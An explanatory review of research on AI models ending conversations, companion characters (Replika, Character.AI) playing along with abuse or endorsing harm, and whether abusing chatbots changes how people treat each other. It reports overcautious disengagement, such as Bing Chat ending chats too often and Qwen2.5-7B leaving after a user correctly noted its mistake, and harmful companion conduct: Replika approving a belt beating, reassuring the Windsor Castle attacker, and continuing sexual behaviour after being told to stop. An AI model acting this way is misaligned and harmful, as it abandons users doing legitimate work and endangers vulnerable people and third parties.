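An assistant that writes "I will leave the conversation here" usually can't leave, because it has to answer the next message. A few companies have given their models a way to leave. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations that became confrontational. Users complained that it ended them too often, and Ensign and colleagues think Microsoft added the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. Auren, a personal growth app that runs on Claude, can block a user for a period the model chooses, or permanently for abuse or other serious violations.

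Anthropic added a similar feature to its chat apps in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* describes it as a response to extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. Claude may end a conversation only when the user explicitly asks or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed. It must not do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ensign and colleagues add that Claude's instructions require it to give a clear warning first.

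Anthropic gives the possible welfare of the model as its main reason for the feature. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers the feature an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving children and for help with terrorism, so the feature addresses harmful requests at least as much as insults. Anthropic also says the feature is relevant to safety more broadly, but doesn't claim it will make users more polite.

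Ending a conversation would be a weak punishment in any case. The user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them. The feature may also be hard to trigger. A journalist who tried for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* found that the model "just kept chatting". More recently, Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, that some Claude models have this ability and that Claude should be free to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing.

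The two Claude models made no hard disengagements in the tests by Guey and colleagues, but the tests didn't include the feature, so they don't show how often the models would use it. Ensign and colleagues had three smaller open models continue real ChatGPT users' conversations and gave them a way to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the option. The researchers estimate that the true range is lower, at 0.06% to 7%, partly because models left more readily when the earlier replies came from a different model.

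Models left without refusing the request in up to 13% of the conversations, depending on the model and method. Besides abuse and harmful requests, models also left when users asked for something disgusting or pretended to be the assistant. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake.

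## Do companion characters put up with abuse or encourage harm?

Default assistants usually object when a user keeps insulting them. A companion character plays someone's friend, lover or enemy in a continuing story, and some users have been cruel to these characters for years. Taylor's 2022 Fortune article, *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it*, describes users of Replika, an app that gives each person an AI companion. One man insulted his AI girlfriend, pretended to hit her and pull her hair, then begged her to forgive him. Taylor credits the news site Futurism with the first report and adds that most people on Reddit thought berating the chatbots was wrong.

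Consensual fiction, abuse of a companion character and a character's endorsement of real harm are easy to confuse. Suppose Mara has a companion character called Leo. If they write a pirate story in which he threatens her and she stabs him, that is consensual fiction, provided that she wants the scene and Leo stops when she asks. If she calls Leo worthless after a bad day, she is abusing the character. If she says she is going to smash Ruth's windows and Leo approves, he is endorsing harm to a real person. Leo could say "Do it" harmlessly in the pirate story, but the same words would be dangerous in reply to Mara's threat against Ruth. Most studies use a computer program to look for violent or insulting language, and such a program can't reliably tell these situations apart.

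### Why a character might play along

Several things make companion characters more likely to accept abuse. A model told to be a devoted girlfriend is unlikely to end a conversation over one insult. Post-training already favours agreeable replies, and companion apps earn money when users come back. The model is also continuing a story, and the most likely continuation of a fight scene is more violence.

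Users add to this pressure. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a site where people create and share characters. Many users wanted a character to keep the same personality and remember the plot. When it didn't, they edited its reply, deleted messages or generated a new answer. One user sent a summary every four messages to remind a character that it wasn't supposed to be nice to them. A user who dislikes a character's objection can remove it in the same way and continue the conversation without it.

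A character can object to abuse without spoiling the story. A proud pirate might answer an insult by drawing his sword or walking out, and he would be less convincing if he put up with it. Whether a persona makes a model more likely to tolerate abuse depends on the character and on what the model's training allows.

### How often characters played along

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied screenshots that people posted to Reddit forums about companion apps in 2022 and 2023. A model that can read images found 39,554 screenshots of conversations and transcribed them with about 90% accuracy. The median conversation had five turns. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm. About 27% of the conversations had at least one turn that scored above 0.5.

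The paper says that users "overwhelmingly initiate" the harmful exchanges, but its own counts don't support this. They give the number of times that each side's first high-scoring turn came at a given point in the screenshot:

| Content | Turn 1: users | Turn 1: chatbots | Turns 2–4: users | Turns 2–4: chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
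| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

In the opening turn, harmful content came more often from users. In later turns, it came more often from chatbots in every category except self-harm. Many of the chatbots' later turns may have been reactions to something the user wrote. Even the opening turn may be a reply to an earlier message, because users chose where each screenshot started.

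Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies to users' high-scoring messages into five types. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They politely refused less than 10% of the time, except after messages about self-harm, which they refused about 12% of the time. About another 27% of replies to self-harm messages were incoherent or didn't answer.

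These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels matched human ones only 61% of the time. Playing along with a sexual message isn't necessarily tolerating abuse, since an adult user may have wanted that from a romantic character. The harassment figure comes closest to measuring abuse of the character, but some of those insults may have been aimed at someone else in the story. One of the five response types combines telling the user off with retaliating, so the results don't show how often a character calmly set a boundary.

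Chu and colleagues also found that the chatbots' replies scored higher for harassment when the user's message did. The link was weak, since raising the user's score from 0 to 1 raised the reply's expected score by only about 0.12. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot accepted the abuse. When one user swore at a character, it responded with hostility rather than submission, screaming "WHAT IS YOUR PROBLEM?!"

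### Replika as facilitator and enabler

In the other large collection of screenshots, the question was what Replika had done wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, gathered 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users had posted between 2017 and 2023. They sorted Replika's part in harmful exchanges into four roles, according to who started the behaviour and how directly Replika took part:

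| Role | Who starts it | What Replika does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Replika | Carries out the harmful behaviour | Tells the user "You're a failure" |
| Instigator | Replika | Encourages the behaviour or makes it seem normal | Says that smoking is cool |
| Facilitator | The user | Joins in or offers help | Says it would be a pleasure to help someone drink too much |
| Enabler | The user | Approves, or fails to discourage it | Agrees with praise for the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler |

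The enabler role comes closest to endorsing harm to real people. One user asked if it was all right to hit their brother with a belt, and Replika said it was fine with that. If the question was sincere, the reply could have contributed to a child being hurt. The facilitator role covers both real plans and make-believe. In one example, a user and Replika pass an imaginary joint back and forth. This harms nobody directly, but Zhang and colleagues worry that such scenes could encourage vulnerable people to use drugs.

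Zhang and colleagues found harmful behaviour by Replika in 29.3% of the excerpts, but they counted much milder faults than approving of violence. Nearly a fifth of the cases were false or misleading statements, such as calling the French Open a golf tournament. GPT-4o did most of the labelling and may have flagged too much, since the two researchers found harm in only 23% of a random sample of 2,000. And because the researchers recorded what Replika did to users, an excerpt in which it meekly accepted an insult might not count as harmful.

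### What shared screenshots leave out

Neither collection can show how common these exchanges are, because people choose which conversations to post. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations contain abuse that the character accepts. If users post 20% of those and 1% of the others, the forum receives 20 of these conversations and 99 others. Accepted abuse then appears in 17% of the posted conversations, but only 1% of all conversations.

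People may also be more likely to post a conversation when the character's reply is funny, such as when it cheerfully agrees to a murder instead of changing the subject. Chu and colleagues found that humour was the most common theme in forum members' reactions to harmful replies. The posts may therefore also overstate the share of abusive messages that characters accept. The bias could run the other way for the cruellest conversations, which people may be ashamed to post.

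Still, the screenshots are good evidence that Replika sent messages approving of violence and that some characters accepted abuse, at least with the models and filters of the time.

### The violence that users ask for

Ma and colleagues identified "violence play", acting out fights or abuse to feel powerful, as one of five reasons people gave for using Character.AI. One user, for example, turned a character's blood into dishwasher liquid when the character towered over them. Violence play appeared in 1,254 forum posts, 5.6% of the total and 15% of those that gave a reason. These figures are uncertain because the program that labelled the posts tended to find more reasons than the researchers did. They also measure what people discuss on the forum rather than how they spend their time on Character.AI.

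People also seek out characters who are violent towards them. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of Character.AI's most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. Violence or abuse featured in 22% of the popular ones and 12% of the random ones. These figures include gangsters and murderers who don't threaten the user, but when violence was part of the relationship, the character was usually the violent one. One character is a boyfriend who yells at and slaps the user, and his description includes the line "You both love each other....right?"

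Among popular characters with a stated gender, 87% of the descriptions included a man, and many put the user in a weaker position, such as a crime boss's captive or a celebrity's assistant. The usual picture of a man abusing an obedient AI girlfriend leaves out many of these stories. Kieserman and colleagues compare them to romantic fiction, where dangerous men are also common. Enjoying such a story doesn't mean someone wants an abusive partner.

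Unlike a novel, though, a companion character responds to the user and can ignore a request to stop. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, unwanted sexual behaviour made up 16% of the harmful cases. In one, Replika grabbed the user by the hair, and when the user told it to stop, it asked whether it should. Fiction is consensual only if the user can leave or change the scene. The descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues studied show how the creators wanted a conversation to begin, but not whether the model later respected a refusal.

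### Tests with complete conversations

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by recording everything people write. For *Beyond Her* (2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues built a site modelled on Character.AI, filled it with versions of popular characters and ran them on GPT-4.1. Over seven days, 102 adults who had used such characters before exchanged 17,305 pairs of messages with them. A moderation classifier and two researchers identified violence in 9.6% of the pairs and harassment in 6.7%. Sexual content, hate and self-harm each appeared in less than 0.5%.

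According to Deng and colleagues, the characters rarely refused violence or harassment, but did refuse explicit sexual requests and hateful remarks. They stayed in character when they refused, so role-play is compatible with setting limits. For example, when someone propositioned Angel Dust, a character from an adult cartoon, he joked about his fees and asked for a better pick-up line. GPT-4.1's training probably explains why the limits applied to sex and hate but rarely to violence. The evidence is thin, with only 23 sexual and 8 hateful pairs. Users' moods also sometimes fell after a refusal.

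The published examples of violence and harassment are also fairly mild. One participant killed a monster alongside a villain from a manga series. Another joked about greedy people being "fat cats", which counted as harassment. Neither participant was abusing the character, and refusing would have been silly. Participants with little depression, loneliness or anxiety had the most flagged messages, at 24%, compared with 6% to 12% in the three more troubled groups. Both violence and harassment became less common during the week.

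Replies to people who describe real problems are more worrying. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable users of Replika, including people with depression or an eating disorder and a man who resents women for rejecting him. Each one chatted with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend about everyday life, then raised risky subjects. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate was 31.2% when the resentful man described violent fantasies and 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for eating.

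An emotion classifier found curiosity in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in 21%, but hardly any disapproval. A caring reply can still steer someone away from harm, so these emotion labels are weaker evidence than the harmful replies themselves. The highest rates come from single scenarios with few replies. Juneja and Lomidze also simulated the users, using a model they chose to stay in role without interrupting for safety reasons. Real people might change the subject or ask for help sooner.

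### Longer conversations and a filter for companions

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten newer models as companions. They created 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a suitable character and a situation, each aimed at one of the 13 harmful behaviours in Zhang and colleagues' study. The simulated user tried to provoke that behaviour over one, three, five or seven turns, while the model playing the companion didn't know what the test was about. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had done it. These are the shares of conversations in which it had:

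| Turns | Average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest average) | Qwen3-32B (highest average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

A one-message test would miss most of these failures. But a longer conversation gives a character more chances to fail, so the increase doesn't show that it becomes more permissive as a relationship develops. If every reply independently had a 9.8% chance of being harmful, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.902⁷), but the real figure was much lower.

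The choice of model mattered far more than the length of the conversation. Even the safest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acted out infidelity in 27% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Whether that is a safety failure depends on the user. A confession of cheating could upset someone deeply attached to a character, but another user might want it as a plot twist.

Liao and colleagues used the failures to train CompanionGuard, a filter that classifies the latest reply in a conversation as harmful or not. They cut each failed conversation off at its first harmful reply and, where possible, paired it with a copy ending one reply earlier, so the filter could learn where the harm began. They scored the filter with F1, which combines the share of harmful replies it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

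CompanionGuard scored 77.5, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna without special training (78.6). It was better at naming the type of harm, averaging 68.3, compared with 57.2 for the best general model. On one set of conversations from real companion apps, its score for detecting harm fell to 59.3, still about twice the score of the general filter it was built from. A filter like this could also interrupt stories that users want. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, complaints that Character.AI blocked too much sexual content were far more common than complaints about unwanted advances.

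Liao and colleagues tested what companions do to users under pressure. They didn't test what companions do when users insult them.

### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act, and received nine years in custody. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, describes his conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika:

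| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November | Chail buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks if she still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai answers that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks if he is mad or delusional, and Sarai says she doesn't think so |
| 17 December | He says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
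| 22 December | He asks about going after his target early, and Sarai reassures him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day. Sarai says she would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

The dates show that Replika didn't give Chail the idea. He had bought the weapon more than three weeks before he joined, and he told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan early that year. Sarai, his Replika character, both encouraged and discouraged him. After he had named the Queen as his target, Sarai still approved of his going ahead early. The character therefore endorsed harm to a real person, in a conversation that also had many features of a romantic fantasy.

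The effect of those replies is much less certain. Chail's psychiatrist, Dr Brown, believed Chail was psychotic and depressed, and that this would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. But he had heard voices since childhood and believed that one of them and the app were the same person, so his memories of Sarai may combine real messages with hallucinations.

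He also told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. If we accept his account as good evidence that Sarai encouraged the attack, we should also count it as evidence that Sarai helped to stop it. He gave both explanations after his arrest, and Hilliard notes that the psychiatrists disagreed on several topics. Sarai's reassurance may well have strengthened his resolve, but he might have gone to Windsor without it.

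### The missing experiment

To find out whether a companion persona makes a model more tolerant of abuse, researchers would have to send the same insults to the same model with and without the persona. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The assistants that Guey and colleagues tested mostly didn't tolerate abuse, whereas Chu and colleagues' companions often played along with harassment. This comparison can't show whether the persona accounts for the difference. The assistants were 2026 models, and the companions dated from 2022 and 2023. Their developers had trained them differently, and the companion apps added their own filters. One study used complete scripts, and the other used screenshots that people had chosen to share. Continuing to fix someone's code also differs from continuing a fight scene. Any of these differences could have caused the gap or made it smaller.

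*Beyond Her* comes closer because every character ran on GPT-4.1. But participants chose their own characters and wrote their own messages, so someone who wanted a hostile exchange could choose a villain. The study also had no default assistant for comparison.

Lu and colleagues kept the model and the message the same in one test of the assistant axis. They told Llama 3.3 70B to be a bitter person who bullies people online and asked how it would express its frustrations. Without intervention, it answered in the first person, with plans for fake accounts and cruel comments. When the researchers shifted its internal activity towards the default assistant, it said in general terms that some people post negative comments out of envy. This suggests that moving away from the assistant can make a model more likely to speak as an abuser. The test doesn't show how the model would react to being abused,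 and changing a model's internal activity is different from giving it a persona prompt.

A proper test could run one model through the same script of escalating abuse with several personas: the default assistant, an AI companion, a devoted human girlfriend and a human girlfriend with more self-respect. Comparing the two girlfriends would show how much the model's response depends on personality rather than on seeming human. Another version could add an instruction never to break character, which many companion prompts may include. Researchers would need to record whether the character objects separately from whether it continues the conversation, since it can do both.

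## Does mistreating an AI change how people treat one another?

Suppose Mara starts swearing at Leo, her companion character, whenever the café has a bad day, and Leo apologises every time. Her sister Ruth might worry that Mara will start swearing at her too, or she might be glad that Mara takes her temper out on Leo instead. If how Mara treats Leo changes how she treats Ruth, psychologists call this carry-over.

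### Rehearsal, release and disposition

Three main accounts describe what abusing an AI does to the abuser. On the rehearsal account, Mara gets used to lashing out at Leo, learns that it has no consequences for her, and does it more readily to Ruth. On the release account, she gets rid of her anger, so Ruth sees less of it. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, call these first two effects "practice" and "relief". On the disposition account, swearing at Leo changes nothing, because people who are cruel to chatbots were already inclined to be cruel to people.

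| Account | How people who choose to abuse AIs treat others | Effect of randomly assigning someone to abuse an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Worse than average | They treat people worse afterwards |
| Release | Unclear, since they may be angrier to begin with | They treat people better afterwards |
| Disposition | Worse than average | No change |

A survey can't show whether abusing AIs makes people treat others worse or whether people already inclined to mistreat others also abuse AIs, because both explanations predict the same correlation. In an experiment, researchers could annoy all the participants, randomly assign them to insult a chatbot, use it politely or do something unrelated, and then observe how each participant treated a real person, both immediately and some weeks later. Random assignment would spread existing dispositions evenly across the groups. The unrelated task is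 necessary because a difference between the other two groups might only mean that being polite had made people kinder.

More than one account could be true. Swearing at Leo might calm Mara tonight and still make her quicker to swear at Ruth next month.

### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to a colleague

The closest experiment to this design is in *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). Americans who supervise other people at work used GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toy company after health complaints, then asked the model to improve its draft. The researchers randomly assigned them to make this request with praise, anger, blame or a neutral tone. Those assigned to blame told the model to feel ashamed of its work.

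After a second task with the model, participants wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting an important product test. The instructions contained the word "oblivious" in invisible white text, which caught 19 people who had pasted them into a chatbot. Two raters scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing who had been told to do what:

| What the email expressed | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
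|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The gap in hostility is large, at roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and participants' dispositions can't easily explain it because they didn't choose their tone. But Bernays and colleagues report no difference between the blame group and the neutral group, so praising ChatGPT may have made people kinder to Jamie while blaming it had no effect. They also don't report more hostile emails after anger, which is closer to abuse than blame is. With only about 38 emails per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

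The tasks were also very similar. Someone who has just told ChatGPT to be ashamed of a poor draft can easily reuse the same words when Jamie confesses to poor work a few minutes later. That is a sort of rehearsal, but it is very different from a lasting habit.

### Letting off steam

The experiment provides little evidence about releasing anger, because the participants had no particular reason to be angry before they were told to act angry. Some people support the idea of releasing anger this way. Guingrich and Graziano describe a designer, Luria, who made a cushion that shakes when someone sticks sharp tools into it, and who proposed a humanlike bust that would respond to pain when people threw knives at it.

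Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical, citing research in which acting out aggression failed to reduce later aggression and sometimes increased it. In one study, people did not get over their anger by writing about it or by writing to the person who had caused it. These findings are a good reason not to recommend insulting chatbots as therapy. They are weaker evidence that insulting a chatbot makes people more aggressive, because the studies didn't involve a chatbot that replies.

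### Demanding conversations and harsher judgements

More experiments have studied ordinary dealings with AI than abuse of it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. The researchers told half of them that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was a person called Alex. Both partners were GPT-4, with slightly different prompts so that Alex would sound human.

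Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, on a scale from 1 to 10. The caption was "Im bearly full!" These are the results:

| Experiment | People analysed | Who would see the rating | How much harsher people were after working with an "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Taylor | d = 0.24 |
| 2 | 526 of 761 | Taylor | d = 0.24 |
| 2 | 526 of 761 | Only the researchers | d = 0.21 |

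The second experiment excluded people who failed a comprehension check, but including them gave much the same result. An effect of 0.24 is small. A randomly chosen person who had worked with the "AI" would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Another 946 people found the captions from the two groups equally funny, so the "AI" hadn't made Taylor's joke seem worse by offering better captions. Participants in the AI group were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot.

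During the caption task, people were more demanding with the "AI" (by 0.53 standard deviations) and treated it more as a tool (by 0.41). They were no less polite to it, so this was not a study of abuse. Tey and colleagues think the demanding attitude carried over to Taylor, but they didn't vary how demanding people were, so something else about the conversation could explain the result. The study also had no group without a partner, so a friendly few minutes with Alex may have made people more generous. In that case, the AI's only harm was that it replaced a person.

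*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a larger pair of experiments, in which 4,171 people played the prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game, each player gains by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate. Participants first played ten rounds with a partner they were told was either a bot or a person, although a simple program made the choices in both cases. They then played ten rounds with a new partner who really was a person.

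People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new person. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in one experiment and 0.74 times as high in the other. If someone would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time, the smaller effect would lower that to about 53%. The smaller effect is more trustworthy because, in the other experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was one too.

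Participants also reported less empathy for a bot before the game began, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. That fits a version of the rehearsal explanation in which people get used to not considering the other party. But the study had no group without a partner, and it measured whether people kept a few points for themselves, which is different from cruelty.

### From one session to a habit

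A paper from 2026 proposes that these small effects add up. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, include Chao Liu of Beijing Normal University. They call their hypothesis "norm leakage", and it works like this:

1. A user finds that short commands get good answers from a chatbot, with no need for courtesy or apology.
2. The chatbot agrees with the user and flatters them, which rewards this way of talking.
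3. The user repeats it every day until it becomes a habit.
4. The habit spreads to conversations with people, whom the user now expects to be just as quick and compliant.

The paper is a Perspective, an article that argues for a position, and it contains no new data. Its evidence for carry-over comes mainly from other researchers' short experiments, including the ones with captions and the prisoner's dilemma. In the caption experiments, Tey and colleagues measured people's more demanding style during the conversation with the AI, and afterwards they measured a rating. The experiments therefore don't show that giving commands to a chatbot leads people to give commands to one another, although Gu and colleagues write in one place that people adopted the more demanding style after dealing with an AI.

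The evidence that flattery makes carry-over worse is also indirect. Gu and colleagues cite the finding by Cheng's group that agreeable advice makes people less willing to make amends, but in those experiments people received advice about a quarrel with another person, and nobody was curt or cruel to the chatbot. Gu and colleagues also say it is unclear how long the effects last or how much they matter outside the laboratory.

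The best-known evidence about habits comes from children. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that children often carried the aggressive tone of their loud commands into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because he thought what worked on Google would work on a parent. This is plausible, and the study was long for its kind. But young children also shout at parents in homes without a voice assistant, and a study of 18 families with no comparison group can't show how much the device added.

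No published study appears to have followed people who abuse companion characters to see how they treat others over time. Such a study would need to compare how each person treated others before and after the abuse began. If Mara was always short with Ruth, researchers couldn't attribute that to her abuse of Leo. If she became shorter with Ruth in the months after she began abusing him, and similar users who didn't abuse their characters stayed the same, rehearsal would be a serious possibility. It would help to ask both Mara and Ruth how Mara had behaved.

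### Who abuses AIs?

Without such comparisons, a link between abusing AIs and mistreating people may only reflect that people who are abusive in general also abuse AIs. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, studied people who had tweeted at two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. They chose 20 users who had been abusive to a robot and 20 who hadn't, and collected 50 of each user's other tweets from around the same time. Of these tweets, 15% were abusive among users who had abused a robot, compared with 3% among the others.

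This is a large difference (d = 1.07), and one rude tweet to a robot is unlikely to have caused it. The users may have had hostile personalities or just been in a bad mood that week; Strait and colleagues can't tell which. Half of the tweets came before the message to the robot and half after. Comparing the two halves might have given some evidence of whether abusing the robot rehearses hostility or releases it, but the paper gives only the combined rate.

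A newer survey links abuse of chatbots to bullying. Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?*, asked 289 people, mainly female students, how often they had bullied others, been bullied, and insulted or threatened conversational AI. Scores for abusing AI could range from 6 (never) to 30:

| Group | People | Average score for abusing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both bullied others and were bullied | 25 | 14.9 |
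| Bullied others | 11 | 11.6 |
| Were bullied | 29 | 6.7 |
| Neither | 224 | 7.0 |

Pál and colleagues conclude that abuse of AI comes from aggression combined with vulnerability, and that a history of bullying others isn't enough to explain it. Their table gives some reason to doubt this. The 11 people who had only bullied others scored significantly higher on abuse of AI than people who had neither bullied nor been bullied, and the difference between those 11 and the people who had also been bullied could easily be due to chance.

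The survey fits the disposition account well but doesn't rule out the others. Someone who has been bullied may insult a chatbot to release anger, as Pál and colleagues suggest, and may still be practising behaviour they could later repeat with people. Pál and colleagues collected the answers at a single point in late 2024, so they can't tell which behaviour came first. They call for studies that follow people for longer.

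People's disposition also matters less when someone in authority tells them to be cruel. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which every participant gave a robot the maximum electric shock when told to.

### Would a more human AI make carry-over stronger?

Guingrich and Graziano think it would. They argue that a humanlike AI activates the same mental model that people use for one another, so how someone treats the AI also affects how they treat people, and that this can happen without the user noticing. In one study of 469 people, whether someone explained an AI's behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions did not reliably predict whether they said it had a mind.

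The experimental evidence is mixed. In the caption and prisoner's dilemma experiments, people treated others worse after dealing with something they thought was a machine, which suggests that a more humanlike AI might do less harm. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found the opposite when they compared machines with each other. They showed 195 people a video of the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. People who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsules. Their average support was 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 among people who saw the parkour video (d = 0.38).

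Kim and McGill suggest that people begin to see humans and machines as similar, which raises their opinion of the machine but lowers their opinion of humans. The pattern reversed when the researchers told participants that the robot could also see X-rays and infrared light, which no human can. Making an AI obviously different from people may therefore protect people, although dancing and parkour differ in more than how human they look.

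Nobody in these experiments mistreated the robot, so Kim and McGill's results suggest that a humanlike AI could lower people's regard for one another even if everyone treats it well. This is a different worry from the idea that abusing an AI is rehearsal for abusing people. None of the experiments described here varies both the persona and the abuse, which researchers would have to do to test whether a human persona strengthens the effect of abuse.

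### Would it help if the AI objected?

Gu and colleagues recommend that chatbots answer demeaning messages calmly but firmly, and tell users when a request is uncivil. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, expect lectures from chatbots to backfire, because people who feel controlled often do more of what they were told not to do. One approach they doubt is an add-on for Amazon's Alexa, released in Italy in 2024, that responds to sexist insults with facts about verbal abuse of women. Their main experimental evidence is a study in which Chinese students reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of gender. Such portrayals are very different from a chatbot saying "please don't talk to me like that", and neither side has tested whether such a reply changes how the user treats people later.

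The prisoner's dilemma experiments offer a hint. The program followed one of four strategies, including always cooperating and "tit for tat", which copies whatever the participant did in the previous round. Always cooperating is a bit like Leo, who accepts anything. Tit for tat is friendly to people who are friendly but doesn't put up with selfishness. Here are the odds that participants later cooperated with a real person, relative to those whose first partner had acted at random:

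| First partner's strategy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Tit for tat | 3.11 | 1.93 |

Participants took advantage of bots that always cooperated, more than they did of supposed people who behaved the same way. But they then treated the next person better than participants with a random partner did. This counts against the fear that a partner who tolerates everything must teach people to be selfish. Participants whose partner played tit for tat treated the next person at least as well, so retaliating had no obvious downside, although Harrell and Traeger don't report a direct test between the two strategies. In the second experiment, the benefits of both strategies faded within the first five rounds.

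People who had played with a partner who was always selfish became less cooperative with the next person as the game went on. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) similarly found that after an AI treated people unfairly, they were less willing to punish an unfair human. A character that answers insults with insults might therefore do more harm than one that politely objects.

### Cruelty and character

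Some people think it is wrong to be cruel to a humanlike AI even if it feels nothing. Their argument resembles Immanuel Kant's view that people have no duties to animals themselves, but that cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy that people need to treat one another well. On this view, Mara has to suppress her sympathy to keep mistreating Leo, because Leo's pleading resembles a person's, and if she does this often, she will have less sympathy when Ruth is upset.

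The strongest objection is to the middle step of this argument. A person who keeps kicking a yelping dog has learned to ignore real suffering, but if Leo can't suffer and Mara knows it, there is no suffering for her to ignore. Similarly, an actor can play a torturer every night without becoming callous. Lima and Morisseau make a similar point about insults, some of which are jokes or experiments to see what the machine will do. They cite a study in which people were far ruder to an early chatbot than they are to one another, apparently because they knew their words were harmless. They also compare the worry to the one about violent video games, since researchers have largely reassessed how those games affect players.

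Guingrich and Graziano would answer that knowing Leo is a program may not be enough, because people, whatever they say they believe, respond to humanlike things as if those things had minds. If so, Mara could be suppressing sympathy without realising it. How often that happens, and whether it makes anyone treat people worse, are empirical questions that existing experiments haven't settled.

The reply is also more convincing for some kinds of abuse than for others. When Mara stabs Leo in their pirate story, she isn't trying to hurt anyone. When she calls him worthless after a bad day, whether she is trying to hurt someone depends on what she thinks she is doing. If she half believes that Leo has feelings and chooses the words that would hurt him most, she is practising an intent to hurt that she could also have towards Ruth. Even if this never affects Ruth, one can reasonably think worse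 of Mara for what it reveals about her, whether or not Leo made her any crueller.

Abuse of an assistant may also affect people who overhear it. Lima and Morisseau doubt that insulting an assistant changes the person who does it, but they accept that sexist abuse of a female-voiced assistant can make such language seem normal to others in the room. If Mara's young nephew hears her shouting at Leo, he may not know that she would never talk to his mother that way.
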